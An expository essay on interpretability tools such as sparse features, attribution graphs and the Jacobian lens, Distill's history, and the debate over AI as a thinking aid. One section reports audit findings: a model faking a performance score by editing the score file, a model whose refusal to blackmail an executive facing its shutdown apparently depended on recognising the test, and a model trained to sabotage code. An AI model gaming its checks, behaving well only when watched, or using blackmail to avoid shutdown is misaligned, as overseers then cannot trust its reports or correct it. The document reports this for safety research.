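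The result resembles the semantic dictionary from the Labrador interfaces, which paired each active channel with a picture. Language-model features have no natural picture, so websites such as Neuronpedia show a short label and pieces of text that activate the feature. A user can still go from an activation to a list of features, and then to examples. The features also keep their meanings across inputs, unlike the groups from matrix factorization in the 2018 article. But as Jørgensen and Hansen point out, an autoencoder is not guaranteed to find every feature.

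### Attribution graphs

Sparse features describe what is active in a model, but not how one feature affects another. In 2025 Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced *attribution graphs* to trace these effects. Olah and Carter were on the team. Each point in a graph is a feature active on one particular prompt, and each arrow estimates how much one feature excites or inhibits another.

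Anthropic researchers later used a graph of interacting features to study how a model determines where to break a line of text. The model outputs the next word if it fits and otherwise starts a new line. A feature for "little room left" might excite the feature for a line break, while a feature for "the next word is short" might inhibit it.

The size of each arrow is an activation multiplied by a weight, much like the contributions of floppy ears and whiskers in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. A reader can also trace a feature back to the earlier ones that raised its activation, as users of that article's interfaces could with channels. The arrows are exact only where later features depend linearly on earlier ones, so the Anthropic team built a simplified copy of the model out of sparse features and held some of its nonlinear steps fixed for each prompt. The arrows describe this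 copy exactly, but the original model may compute the same answer in a different way.

An attribution graph also explains less than a circuit in *Zoom In* because it covers a single prompt, whereas the car detector's weights apply to every photograph. Researchers have to compare many graphs, or change features and observe the effect, before making a general claim.

### Sparse features against prompts

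People can use sparse features to control a model as well as to read it. In the two-neuron example, suppose the activations are (3.2, 4.1) and a user wants to add a car. The autoencoder finds only a dog feature of 5.2, which rebuilds the activations as (3.12, 4.16) and leaves an error of (0.08, −0.06). The user sets the car feature to 10, and the program adds the error back:

```
5.2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 10 × (0, 1) + (0.08, −0.06)  =  (3.2, 14.1)
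```

Restoring the error means that the edit changes only the car feature and keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

Wu and colleagues also tested sparse features on AxBench, where prompts had steered much better than averaged vectors. The sparse features did worse than a simple difference of averages at both detecting concepts and steering. An autoencoder finds its features without labelled examples, so it had less information about each concept than the methods that trained on 144 examples.

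The feature labels may also have put sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage in AxBench. Language models wrote the labels, and AxBench took its concepts from them. If a label is wrong, the feature gets a low score for failing to produce something it never represented.

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced these labels with tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They looked for features that were active in most posts with a tag and in few others. Suppose 100 posts have the tag "baseball", and a feature is active in 80 of them and in 20 other posts. Then 80% of the posts in which the feature is active have the tag, and the feature is active in 80% of the posts with the tag. They combined the two percentages into one score and adjusted it so that rare and common tags were comparable. They then dropped features that seemed unlikely to affect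 the output and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas AxBench used one setting for all of them.

With these changes, sparse features performed almost as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompts. The study shows that well-chosen features can steer a model far better than AxBench had suggested. It does not show that a user could find a good feature for any concept they had in mind, because keeping only the best matches excludes concepts for which no good feature was found.

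Features may have more of an advantage in preventing unwanted behaviour. Wu and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and others, who used sparse features to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in its code. No other method they tested gave better control without damaging the model's other abilities more. But for most users who only want a certain kind of text, the comparison with prompts gives little reason to learn a new set of controls.

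### Reading a model's unspoken words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a way of reading activations that needs neither an autoencoder nor labels. The method, called the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, estimates how strongly an activation vector tends to make the model produce each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, either immediately or later.

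The lens uses gradients, like the Distill interfaces, but averages them over a thousand prompts and over later positions in the text. Suppose the activation vector is (4, 5), and two prompts give these gradients for the word "spider":

| | First number | Second number | Score for (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 17 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | −1 | 4 × 1 + 5 × (−1) = −1 |
| Average | 2 | 0 | 4 × 2 + 5 × 0 = 8 |

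The second number raises the score in one prompt and lowers it in the other, so averaging removes its effect and leaves the activation's general tendency to lead to "spider".

The researchers read the results in an interactive viewer, a grid with one cell for every combination of token position and layer. Each cell contains the highest-ranked word, though in roughly the first third of the layers the words are mostly noise. A user can point at a cell, open the full ranking for its position or layer, and pin a word to follow its rank through the model. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the viewer also showed "halfway" and "done". The Labrador interfaces had a similar grid of positions, with a legend that listed the classes each cell supported most.

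Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes several tests that changed the activations. In one, the researchers prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced its pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. When they removed the strongest word patterns throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The researchers predicted what an edit would do and then made it, which is the kind of evidence *Zoom In* had called for.

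Anthropic also used the lens in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An auditor asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens while the model entered the false values. That supports the view that the edit was deliberate, but the edit itself was already visible in the model's actions.

The lens was more useful in a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an invented scenario, the model could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, but it never did. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers switched off these and related patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. So its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test, which someone who read only its answers could have missed.

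In another experiment, colleagues had trained a model to write subtly sabotaged code. When it received ordinary coding requests, the lens showed "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of its responses. Nothing similar appeared for an unmodified model. Olah's auditing game is a harder test, because the researchers here knew in advance that the model was faulty, whereas a player in the game does not know what to look for.

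Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He reported this in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic had invited. He found the evidence for a store of intermediate results convincing but was less sure about some of its finer properties. He expected the lens to be moderately useful in audits as a source of hypotheses, though it would produce many false positives and could miss important problems. Geirhos and colleagues had recommended much the same role for feature visualization.

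### Training on what a model would say

The 2018 article warned that training a model to look right in an interface might teach it to mislead the interface's users. *Understanding RL Vision* repeated the concern and asked for explanations that do not come from rewarding whatever people approve of. Gurnee and colleagues tried a less direct approach, *counterfactual reflection training*. They interrupted a model mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. They did not train it on the task or reward it for what appeared in the lens.

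The model then behaved less dishonestly on the researchers' evaluations when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. These words are weak evidence by themselves, because the lens measures what a model tends to say, which the training had changed. Removing the new patterns gave stronger evidence. Most of the improvement disappeared, so the patterns seem to have affected the behaviour.

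This reduces the most obvious danger in the 2018 proposal, because the training does not optimise the display. But developers would still be selecting for appearance if they ran many versions of the training and kept whichever produced the most reassuring words.

### Who reads the features

The Distill interfaces depended on a person looking at each feature. A patient group could attempt that for the 7,000 or so units of InceptionV1, but not for the 16 million patterns in OpenAI's browser for GPT-4. At one minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 130 years to see them all. Olah had anticipated part of this problem. Hubinger reports that Olah imagined a full explanation of a network as readable code, perhaps as long as the kernel of the Linux operating system.

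Language models now write the labels for sparse features, usually after reading examples that activate them. In AxBench, a language model also wrote the training examples for each concept and graded the steered answers. A researcher can therefore compare thousands of features without looking at any of them. Jørgensen and Hansen also used a language model for grading, but their labels came from people's own tags, and features with those labels steered much better. They changed feature selection and steering strengths at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the labels.

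Automatic labels can hide distinctions that pictures would show, a loss Olah and Satyanarayan had wanted to avoid. Someone comparing the pictures of InceptionV1's various floppy-ear detectors may notice a distinction they had never made before, which they would not find by reading the label "floppy ear" several times. The J-lens has this problem more severely because it can show only what a single token expresses. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases, but these still rely on words people already use.

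For an auditor who wants to know whether a model has recognised a test, the word "fake" is more useful than an unfamiliar picture that takes an hour to understand. But a medium for thought has to let people express something they could not express before. If a language model examines the features and gives a person its conclusion, the person is relying on one model to understand another.

People still read such displays themselves. Gurnee and colleagues used their viewer throughout the research. Using the same method, Nanda unexpectedly found that when Qwen processed ambiguous sentences, the lens showed Chinese characters meaning roughly "what does this mean". His preliminary evidence suggested that these characters affected how the model resolved the ambiguity. But these readers are interpretability researchers, a much narrower group than the designers, artists and scientists Carter and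 Nielsen had in mind.

Hubinger had already disagreed with Olah's expectation that models would become harder to understand once their concepts grew alien. He thought this would happen only if people read the models unaided, and that a person with AI assistance might continue to understand stronger models. That would preserve the safety benefit if the assistant were reliable, but the person would depend on the assistant to translate the concepts and might never learn to think with them.

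## The interactive article as a scientific medium

Most people encountered the Labrador interfaces and activation atlases in a Distill article, where they could point at a picture or drag a slider without installing anything. Distill's editors thought of such an article as an interface too, to an idea rather than a model. They also had a theory about why researchers produced so few of these articles, and they ran the journal accordingly.

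### Research debt

Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, argued that much of the difficulty of learning a research field is avoidable. They compared it to technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. When authors put too little effort into explaining an idea, every reader has to put more into understanding it, and the missing explanatory work builds up as research debt.

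If each of N researchers spends a hours explaining their own work and b hours understanding each colleague's, the cost per person is

```
a + b·(N − 1)
```

Suppose 100 researchers each spend 10 hours explaining their own work and 2 hours reading each colleague's paper. Each of them spends 10 + 198 = 208 hours in total. If they all spend 40 hours explaining and this halves the reading time, the total falls to 40 + 99 = 139 hours. In a group of ten, the same change would raise the total from 28 hours to 49, so better explanations save time mainly in large fields. They are rare because a researcher who makes the extra effort alone loses 30 hours, even though her colleagues save 99 hours between them.

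Olah and Carter thought research debt came not only from bad writing but also from researchers often publishing ideas before anyone, including themselves, had fully digested them. Finding a better notation or picture can change the idea itself and may take as much understanding as the original discovery, so a field cannot leave this work to non-experts. They thought many researchers wanted to do it but had no career path, few role models and little recognition, because others did not see it as a real contribution to research.

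Distill was meant to give explanations and interactive diagrams academic recognition. Distill (2021) later said the journal was founded as "an adapter between traditional and online scientific publishing". If a peer-reviewed journal published such work, its authors could list it alongside ordinary papers when they applied for jobs. The editors took only work that differed substantially from anything formally published elsewhere, because they did not want Distill to look like a blog that accompanied the real papers.

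### A diagram that taught its author something

The editors' favourite example of an interface to an idea was an article about momentum, a method that speeds up the training of neural networks. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights w a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Momentum also keeps part of the previous movement:

```
gradient descent    w ← w − α·gradient

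with momentum       z ← β·z + gradient
                    w ← w − α·z
```

Here α is the step size and β sets how much of the earlier movement carries over. *Why Momentum Really Works* (Goh, 2017) works out exactly how momentum behaves on a simple bowl-shaped error surface, because Goh thought the common picture of a heavy ball rolling downhill left too much unexplained.

On such a surface, the error splits into separate components. Each has a number λ, called an eigenvalue, which measures how sharply the bowl curves in that direction. A step of gradient descent multiplies a component by 1 − αλ, so components shrink at different speeds. One of Goh's diagrams has three components, with sliders that let the reader change α and β. With the best settings from his formulas, each step multiplies the size of each component by roughly this factor in the long run:

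| Eigenvalue | Gradient descent | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Gradient descent removes only 2% of the slowest components at each step, and momentum removes about 18% of all three.

According to Distill's editors, Goh discovered gaps in his thinking when he turned his mental picture into a working interface, and found that momentum flattens the spectrum of eigenvalues in surprising ways. The equal values in the right-hand column are probably an example of this flattening. An author can draw a static figure to match what they already believe, but an interactive figure has to calculate the result for every position of the sliders, and some results may surprise the author.

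This story comes from the editors, who were describing what had worked well at their own journal. Goh does not tell it in the article. The diagram did not expose every gap, since an anonymous reviewer found two significant errors in the manuscript and a reader later found another in an equation.

Goh also had a lot of help. Carter completely redesigned many of the interactive diagrams, Olah edited everything from the structure to the alignment of the equations, and Nielsen supplied the title.

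### A large readership and a tired staff

By August 2018, Distill had attracted more than a million readers and 2.9 million page views. Its 12 papers averaged 23 citations each, which would have put it in the top 2% of journals in a standard index. The editors called this comparison somewhat unfair, since a journal that publishes very little can more easily limit itself to influential papers. With only 12 papers, one or two highly cited ones could also account for much of the average.

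Some articles linked to notebooks, web pages in which a reader can rerun and change the code behind a diagram. More than 6,000 readers opened one, but they were only about 3% of those who viewed the articles with links. The editors were pleased, because a reader could go from studying a diagram to running a new experiment within minutes.

Most researchers lacked the design skills for such articles, so the editors helped them, as they had helped Goh, spending between 20 and 80 hours on each article. The editors were unpaid and had full-time research jobs, and by 2018 they were badly overstretched. They had not managed to award a prize for good explanations, which had attracted 59 submissions, some of them whole lecture series. They planned to make review more formal, recruit more editors and find ways of teaching that did not require tens of hours per author.

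### The hiatus

On 2 July 2021 Distill announced a one-year hiatus and warned that it might become permanent. The editors no longer believed that a journal would get unconventional work taken seriously, because open-minded institutions already valued good work wherever it appeared and conservative ones ignored it even in a journal. They also thought authors were held back mainly by the effort these articles took and the rare combination of scientific and design skill they required, more than by the lack of a venue.

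In 2017 Olah and Carter had put more weight on the lack of recognition. Both explanations could be true, because more people would make the effort if it counted towards a career. The editors offered no data on how hiring committees had treated Distill papers, so their change of mind was based on experience.

The editors had better support for their claims about their own working conditions. An editor who had spent 50 hours improving an article then had to decide whether to reject it. Their advice often came too late because an article's fundamentals were already fixed when it arrived. Some editors contributed so much that authors offered them co-authorship, but as co-authors they could no longer judge the article independently. Critics also accused the journal of promoting its own editors, who wrote a noticeable share of its articles because so few other people did this kind of work. In response,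 the editors held back several of their own articles that they thought readers would value.

The editors blamed these conflicting goals, and standards they could not keep up, for burnout among several volunteers. Reviews had become slow, and the editors worried that running Distill half-heartedly might discourage someone else from starting a better journal. They wanted to preserve Distill's original character, so they did not look for successors. For most papers they recommended self-publication after informal review by colleagues, with formal review concentrated on important or controversial work.

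### Do readers understand more?

Interactive articles are worth the effort only if they help people. Fred Hohman reviewed the research with Matthew Conlen and others for a 2020 article in Distill. He later told Storybench, a journalism website, that the techniques give "a moderate boost in information retention".

The studies behind that summary had mixed results. Conlen (2021) reprinted the review as a chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles*. McKenna and colleagues found that most people preferred stories that advanced as they scrolled or clicked to static ones, but scrolling and clicking did not differ significantly in how well they engaged readers. Zhi and colleagues found that people understood more from a slideshow than from a vertical scroll. Educational games motivated students and at least did not reduce what they learned. Researchers still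 disagreed about whether animation generally conveys information better than a well-designed static picture, although it does help show changes from one state to another. Drawing data points as little people instead of circles did not increase empathy.

In *Do Interactive Simulations in Journal Articles Promote Learning?*, Patel, Kuo and Wenzel studied a case closer to Distill's own. They gave undergraduates new to the subject one of three versions of a psychology paper, with images, videos, or simulations in which readers could try the experimental tasks themselves. The simulation version had the best results on a test afterwards and on a questionnaire. This supports the format, but trying a task is an unusually direct way to learn what its participants did, and an abstract argument such as Goh's may benefit less.

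In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people read plain-language summaries of research, first static ones by human writers and then interactive ones from a language model. They understood more with the interactive summaries, but practice may explain part of the gain because everyone read the static ones first. The interactive summaries were also significantly shorter, which makes the result harder to interpret. Readers who considered themselves familiar with a topic tended to score lower with both kinds of summary, perhaps because they were overconfident, though this pattern might not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

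Readers also have to use the interactive parts. Conlen, Kale and Heer (2019), in *Capture & Analysis of Active Reading Behaviors for Interactive Articles*, recorded more than 50,000 visits to three articles, on tuning a guitar, musical rhythm and a group of methods for visualising data. Visits to the guitar article fell into patterns. Some people previewed the page and then read it, some mainly used the tuner, and others scrolled through and left. These records cannot show what anyone learned. The New York Times reported that only a fraction of its readers used interactive graphics. Readers who don't interact are in effect reading a static article, even though an interactive one takes much longer to make.

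The case for interactive articles is therefore modest for readers in general, and stronger where a reader can try something that is hard to describe. Goh also gained from making his diagram, a separate benefit that none of these studies measured.

### What came after the journal

Much of the later work follows the editors' advice to self-publish. They had praised David Ha, one of the makers of sketch-rnn, for publishing articles on standalone websites using Distill's free template. A standalone site also gives authors from several institutions a neutral place to publish. Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research, including the attribution graphs of 2025, as interactive articles in an online series called the Transformer Circuits Thread. A company that pays its researchers to write such articles avoids the problem of academic credit, but this does little to help doctoral students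 elsewhere.

Academic venues have also opened up a little. The machine learning conference ICLR has a track for blog posts, where Pedregosa's *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Momentum* (2023) covered some of the same ground as Goh. The VISxAI workshop accepts interactive explanations of AI. Distill's original theory may have been less mistaken than its editors concluded, since conferences can give credit for unusual formats without a separate journal. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) still took Distill as a model, and expected a period of experiments with new interfaces for communicating research.

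Making the articles remained the harder problem. Conlen's language Idyll let authors add ready-made sliders to ordinary text, and anything that depended on a slider's value updated automatically. It was still too technical for some people, so he built a drag-and-drop editor, Idyll Studio. A third tool, Fidyll, produced an interactive article, a PDF, a slideshow and a video from one source file. Authors using any of the three still had to supply any specialised graphics themselves, which was a large part of the work at Distill.

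Language models can now write that code. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating ViviDoc*, built a system that turns a topic such as "What is the rank of a matrix?" into an interactive document. One program plans the document, a second writes the text and code, and a third checks the result. The person can edit the plan before any code exists. For each diagram, the plan lists four things, shown here for a lesson on π:

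| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| State | Radius r from 0.5 to 5, with circumference, diameter and their ratio calculated from it |
| Render | A circle of the right size, with the three calculated values as labels |
| Transition | Dragging a slider changes r and updates everything else |
| Constraint | The ratio stays at about 3.14159 whatever r is |

Three experts compared two sets of documents on ten topics, both produced by the language model Gemini 3.0 Flash. One set was made from plans that nobody had edited, and the other from a single request. The experts did not know which was which. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the planned documents 4.17 for content and the others 2.07, and for the quality of the interaction they gave 4.00 and 2.40. Three more people, all with experience in the field, tried editing the plans and found it easy.

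Tang and colleagues collected 101 existing interactive documents but did not have the experts rate the team's own documents against them, and they did not test whether readers learned anything. They also overstated the mixed evidence when they wrote that studies confirm a significant improvement in comprehension from interactive articles.

They estimate that making such an article by hand often takes days or weeks. Generating a first version now takes far less human work, so the programming almost certainly takes less time. We don't know how much time this saves overall, because Distill's editors also spent time on the writing and on working out what a diagram should show.

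ViviDoc's planner writes down the insight that readers should discover, which the plan calls the constraint, before the diagram exists. Goh's diagram was useful to him because it showed something he had not planned. An author who plays with a generated diagram could still be surprised in the same way, but would have to work out whether the surprise was a discovery or a bug in code the author did not write.

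## The claim that interfaces change how people think, and Bret Victor's objection

Goh learned something about momentum because he had to build the diagram himself. Carter and Nielsen expected finished interfaces to change the people who merely use them. Their argument in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* has four steps:

1. People think with representations that other people invented, such as words, graphs, maps and algebra.
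2. A trained model picks up principles that nobody programmed into it.
3. An interface can turn those principles into operations that a person can apply.
4. People who use the operations often enough internalise them and start to think with them.

They concluded that AI systems can help people invent new cognitive technologies, and so expand the range of thoughts people can have.

Bret Victor, an interface designer who had worked at Apple, was the essay's sharpest critic, but he accepted its first step, that interfaces change how people think. He had argued for it three years earlier in *The Humane Representation of Thought* (Victor, 2014), using the example of William Playfair. In 1786, Playfair drew trade figures as a kind of map, with time running from left to right and money from bottom to top. Until then, people had read such figures from tables. Playfair's plot let them use their existing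 skill at reading maps, and most branches of science now depend on plots.

The font model partly supports the second step. Professional type designers already kept the space inside a bold "A" open, so beginners can learn some of what they know by using the tool. The example does not show a model finding a principle that was new to everyone.

The third and fourth steps depend on what a user internalises. Carter and Nielsen pointed out that most people think about shoes in terms like "size 11, black". Someone who edits shoes with the iGAN might start to think in terms of changes, such as a higher top or an added heel, and could plan with these ideas and share them with friends. That seems plausible, but learning the operation "make it bolder" is different from learning why the enclosed space should stay open, and a user could move the slider for years without noticing that principle.

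Carter and Nielsen admitted the principle stays implicit, and hoped later models would display such principles. They saw some progress in InfoGAN, a GAN whose training encourages particular latent numbers to control recognisable qualities, but thought the goal was a long way off.

The essay therefore contains two standards for a good tool. A tool meets the weaker standard if its operations become part of how people plan, as the clone stamp does for Photoshop users. It meets the stricter one if people who learn the interface also learn the deepest principles of its subject. The font tool might meet the weaker standard, but its makers said it did not meet the stricter one.

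### Feynman's diagrams and the case for strangeness

Carter and Nielsen thought a really new interface would probably seem strange at first. Their main example comes from quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. In the 1940s Julian Schwinger and Shin'ichirō Tomonaga developed it with conventional algebra, while Richard Feynman drew diagrams of the interactions. When Schwinger and Feynman presented their work at a 1948 workshop, the audience acclaimed Schwinger but could not follow Feynman. "My machines came from too far away," Feynman said later. Physicists slowly came to understand the diagrams and found them more powerful, and some suspected Schwinger's students at Harvard of using them in secret.

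The two approaches are mathematically equivalent, so the diagrams' advantage must have come from the representation. Carter and Nielsen argued that such a representation looks strange because it shows relationships nobody has seen before, and that a good one leaves out much of what is familiar. They wanted designers to find and amplify this strangeness, which goes against the usual advice that beginners should be able to use an interface immediately. They compared the ease of a conventional interface to that of a formulaic romance novel. They thought this ease was fine for mundane tasks but did little to change how anyone thinks.

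Carter and Nielsen agreed that strangeness has no value in itself. Their examples, which also include cubism and Stravinsky's *Rite of Spring*, are all strange works that succeeded. Many other strange works probably failed because they were just confusing, so a designer whose users are confused cannot tell from these examples whether to keep going.

The font tool is familiar, since every word processor offers bold and italic. The unlabelled regions of an activation atlas come closer to the strangeness Carter and Nielsen described.

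### Craft, new principles and the tests of success

Carter and Nielsen answered the worry that generative interfaces would produce only clichés by distinguishing two modes of creativity, craft and the discovery of new principles, though they admitted that this division was too simple. They expected the tools to become powerful for craft as the models improved. For discovering new principles, they suggested adding operations that deliberately take the user out of the latent space, or into its less probable regions.

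Their thought experiment about cubism rests on a comparison with physics. Thermodynamics and statistical mechanics reduce the behaviour of many molecules to a few variables, such as temperature. In 1924, physicists used these theories to predict a phase of matter that nobody had seen, the Bose-Einstein condensate, in which many atoms share one quantum state. By analogy, a strong enough model of earlier painting might contain abstractions that no painter had found yet. Someone who came across a cubist picture in the model would still have to recognise it as the start of a style rather than a bad painting, which might be the harder part.

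AI researchers usually judge a system by its score on a benchmark. Carter and Nielsen instead wanted to know whether a system helps people think and create in new ways, which they conceded is subjective and hard to measure. Their three long-term tests were whether creators use the system widely, whether it leads to remarkable new styles in art, and whether it helps scientists in other fields understand things they otherwise could not. A tool that does all the work for its users could easily pass the first test and might pass the second, since only the third requires anyone to understand more than before.

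### Does the user understand more?

Victor made understanding his main requirement. On 18 November 2017, sixteen days before the essay appeared, he emailed its authors about a draft. He told them plainly that he was opposed, and later published the email as *Is this the civilization we really want?* (Victor 2017). They thanked him in the essay but kept nearly every passage he had criticised, with small changes of wording. For instance, they wrote in the draft that the bolding interface "automatically" makes the principle about enclosed space available to the user, but cut that word from the published sentence.

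Victor asked whether the interface makes the bold font available or knowledge of the principle. He argued that a tool augments someone's intelligence only if it leaves them with a better understanding of the subject. For fonts, that would mean the user develops an eye for what matters to skilled designers, or can at least state the criteria. He thought a good book or class does this, whereas the font tool "generates ugly fonts for ordinary people who don't know any better".

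Carter and Nielsen conceded much of Victor's factual point when they admitted that the principle stays implicit. They still counted the font tool as a cognitive technology because they thought new operations were enough, so the dispute is partly about what "augmentation" should mean.

Victor also thought such tools could do harm. He quoted Alan Kay's analogy that a healthy limb withers if it is fitted with a prosthesis. Kay compared most computers to cars, which carry people while their muscles waste, and wanted computers to be more like bicycles, which amplify the rider's effort. Victor cited Sherry Turkle's book *Simulation and Its Discontents* for cases of students and professionals who worked faster with computational tools but understood less and made glaring mistakes.

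Dynamicland, the non-profit research lab that Victor founded, illustrates the same idea by comparing an abacus with a calculator. People who have learned on an abacus can still calculate without it, but a calculator gives its user only the answer. *Cognitive Artifacts* also uses the abacus as an example of a "complementary" tool, one that people can internalise, and contrasts such tools with "competitive" ones. A researcher could test the font tool in the same way by asking people who had used it for a month to draw a bold "A" by hand, and checking whether they left the space open.

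The published essay does not discuss whether its tools might weaken the people who use them. But the objection is also awkward for Victor, because he argued in his 2014 talk that every medium strengthens some abilities and lets others waste away. He included print, which he credited with much of humanity's intellectual progress. Rejecting a tool just because it weakens an ability would therefore mean rejecting books too. The gains have to be weighed against the losses, and neither Victor nor Carter and Nielsen measured them for the font tool.

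### Cultural context, choice and invention

Victor next objected that a font gets much of its meaning from where people have seen it. When he used the typeface Optima in a design at Apple, his boss told him to stop because Apple was not an Italian restaurant or the Munich Olympics. A model trained on the pixels of 50,000 fonts has no information about such associations, and nothing in the essay answers this objection. A user could collect examples from restaurant signs and make an "Italian restaurant" vector, but it would capture only the shapes the signs have in common.

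Victor also asked what a person creates with the shoe tool, since the user seems only to select. Carter and Nielsen come closest to answering this when they describe pix2pix, where a striking picture comes from combining the user's unusual drawing with what the network has learned. Victor found one such picture, a cat made of bread, random. He contrasted it with the grotesque work of the artist Cyriak, who builds whole worlds with their own demented logic.

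Selecting and creating are less distinct than Victor implied. The musician who composed with Latent Loops did some of each. Victor's objection applies best to tools that only let the user select.

Victor also disliked the description of a font designer's work as "competent recombination". He did not feel that he was recombining anything when he made music or wrote an essay, and the phrase reminded him of the machines in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that produce pulp novels. Carter and Nielsen had written that such work involves many creative choices. They could be right that most new fonts recombine existing practice, even if designers experience the work very differently.

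The essay answers one of Victor's objections more fully. The iGAN was designed to stop users from "falling off" the space of natural images. Victor objected that invention means leaving what people believe to be natural, so a tool that augments intelligence should help them leave. He acknowledged that the draft dealt with this in a later section. In the published version, Carter and Nielsen respond with the operations for leaving latent space, the artists who use imperfect GANs, and pix2pix's strange cats. This response shows that their programme need not confine people to the expected. But the operations were only suggested, and neither the font tool nor the iGAN had them.

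### Who finds the principles

Carter and Nielsen hoped that models would discover deep principles, recognise them and display them. Victor thought this outsourced so much to the machine that little was left for intelligence augmentation. Having the model explain a principle addresses the first objection, that users may never learn a principle that stays implicit, but it means that users don't discover the principle themselves.

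This problem seems avoidable, because people don't have to discover every principle themselves. They also learn principles from books and classes, and Victor approved of both. A model that taught typography as well as a good book should satisfy his first requirement.

Victor also worried about which principles the models would find. Infinitely many theorems follow from any set of axioms, and people pursue the few they care about because they are beautiful, help to cure diseases or have become a famous challenge, as Fermat's last theorem did. People might treat a model's principles as important just because the model had found them, and might lose the ability to find their own. The essay doesn't reply to this either. One possible reply is that the font tool's users decide which quality to look for when they choose the examples.

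Carter and Nielsen wrote that changing how one thinks would still be worthwhile even if machines came to outdo people at most cognitive tasks, just as people enjoy learning chess although computers play it better. They thought that in storytelling, the process of making the story often matters more than the result. This is close to Victor's view, and it is also a reason to be wary of any tool that shortens the process.

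### Questions of fact and of value

Evidence could settle some of this dispute. Most of Victor's objections combine a question that researchers could study with one that depends on what people care about:

| Subject | Question of fact | Question of value |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Do users design worse letters without the tool than people who never had it? | Which skills is it acceptable to lose in exchange for speed? |
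| Context | Do users choose fonts that strike readers as out of place? | Does it matter if people forget where a typeface came from? |
| Selection | Do users feel that the result is their own work? | Does choosing a design deserve as much respect as making one? |
| Cubism | Could a model of earlier painting lead someone to cubist pictures? | Would the pictures matter if no artist had meant anything by them? |

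The Cococo study has some bearing on the question about selection. Beginners felt a piece of music was more their own when they had more control over the model, but the study did not compare this with writing music unaided.

Victor asked why it would be good for the cubism experiment to succeed, without claiming that it would fail. He thought the beauty of cubism lay in what the artist was telling the viewer about being human. Carter and Nielsen could answer that a person would be exploring the model and might mean something by the picture they chose to keep.

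Victor's strongest reaction was purely about values. He saw nothing wrong with representing a gas as a point in a space of a few dimensions, but suggested that some people would find it repugnant to treat Sophocles and Tolstoy as two settings of the same parameters. A more accurate model would not remove that objection and might strengthen it.

### Victor's and Nielsen's later views

Victor's lab, Dynamicland, has kept to his position. In *Realtalk replies*, a list of its views on various topics, it gives the 2017 email as its view on AI. In its FAQ, it describes generative tools as a virulent form of "outsourcing understanding". It is more willing to accept text recognition and speech transcription, cautiously and for minor purposes, because people can use these without giving up their own learning.

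The lab's alternative is Realtalk, a computing environment in which people work side by side and program physical objects on a table. The lab's researchers were surprised to find that people could change and recombine the system more freely when the computer had less information about what was going on. The font tool takes the opposite approach, since its usefulness depends on how much information about fonts its model contains. Dynamicland reports that a thousand participants made hundreds of projects in its first space. Those figures don't show whether the participants understood more afterwards, so the evidence for the lab's approach has much the same gap as Carter and Nielsen's.

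Nielsen returned to the subject several times. Matuschak and Nielsen (2019) were disappointed that computers had not changed thought as much as older tools such as writing. In the interview *Michael Nielsen on being a wise optimist about science and technology* (2025), he said that even if nobody built another AI model, people could probably keep improving the interfaces to existing ones for a century. He guessed that people were seeing about 0.1% of what the models could do. The number is a figure of speech, but he evidently still thought interfaces were neglected.

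In that interview he also praised deep research tools, which write a report on a question in about ten minutes. He used them for questions he would previously have dropped. This is cognitive outsourcing, which the 2017 essay had also called important. He expected AI to become much more agentic, partly because companies had strong economic reasons to build such systems.

By 2026 Nielsen was less sure what people should do with a model's knowledge. On the Dwarkesh Podcast that April, he described three ways to regard AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. It might be useful without explaining anything, it might contain many small explanations that researchers could extract, or it might be a new kind of explanation that people can work with as a whole. He compared the third possibility to equations a hundred pages long, which were useless in 1920 but became workable once software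 could manipulate them. For trained models, he said, "We don't have the verbs yet." In the 2017 essay's terms, people still lack operations for working with the representations in these models.

The interview is also relevant to an objection that the essay left unanswered. Carter and Nielsen had compared generative models to scientific theories, and Victor replied that scientists care most about facts that do not fit, because a single wrong prediction invalidates a theory. Nielsen's examples show that a wrong prediction does not always do so. When Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and predicted another planet, Neptune, which they found. They tried the same approach with Mercury, but the planet they predicted did not exist, and explaining Mercury's orbit required a new theory. Victor's contrast is still partly right, since nobody saw the font model's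 missing "Q" tails as a clue to how letters work.

Nielsen had come close to Victor's view of learning. He said he still remembered, 15 years later, some essays that had taken him three months, but had learned little from those he wrote in a couple of days. He thought being stuck might be the most important part of the process. If so, an interface that makes exploration effortless could remove some of the struggle that helps people internalise an idea.

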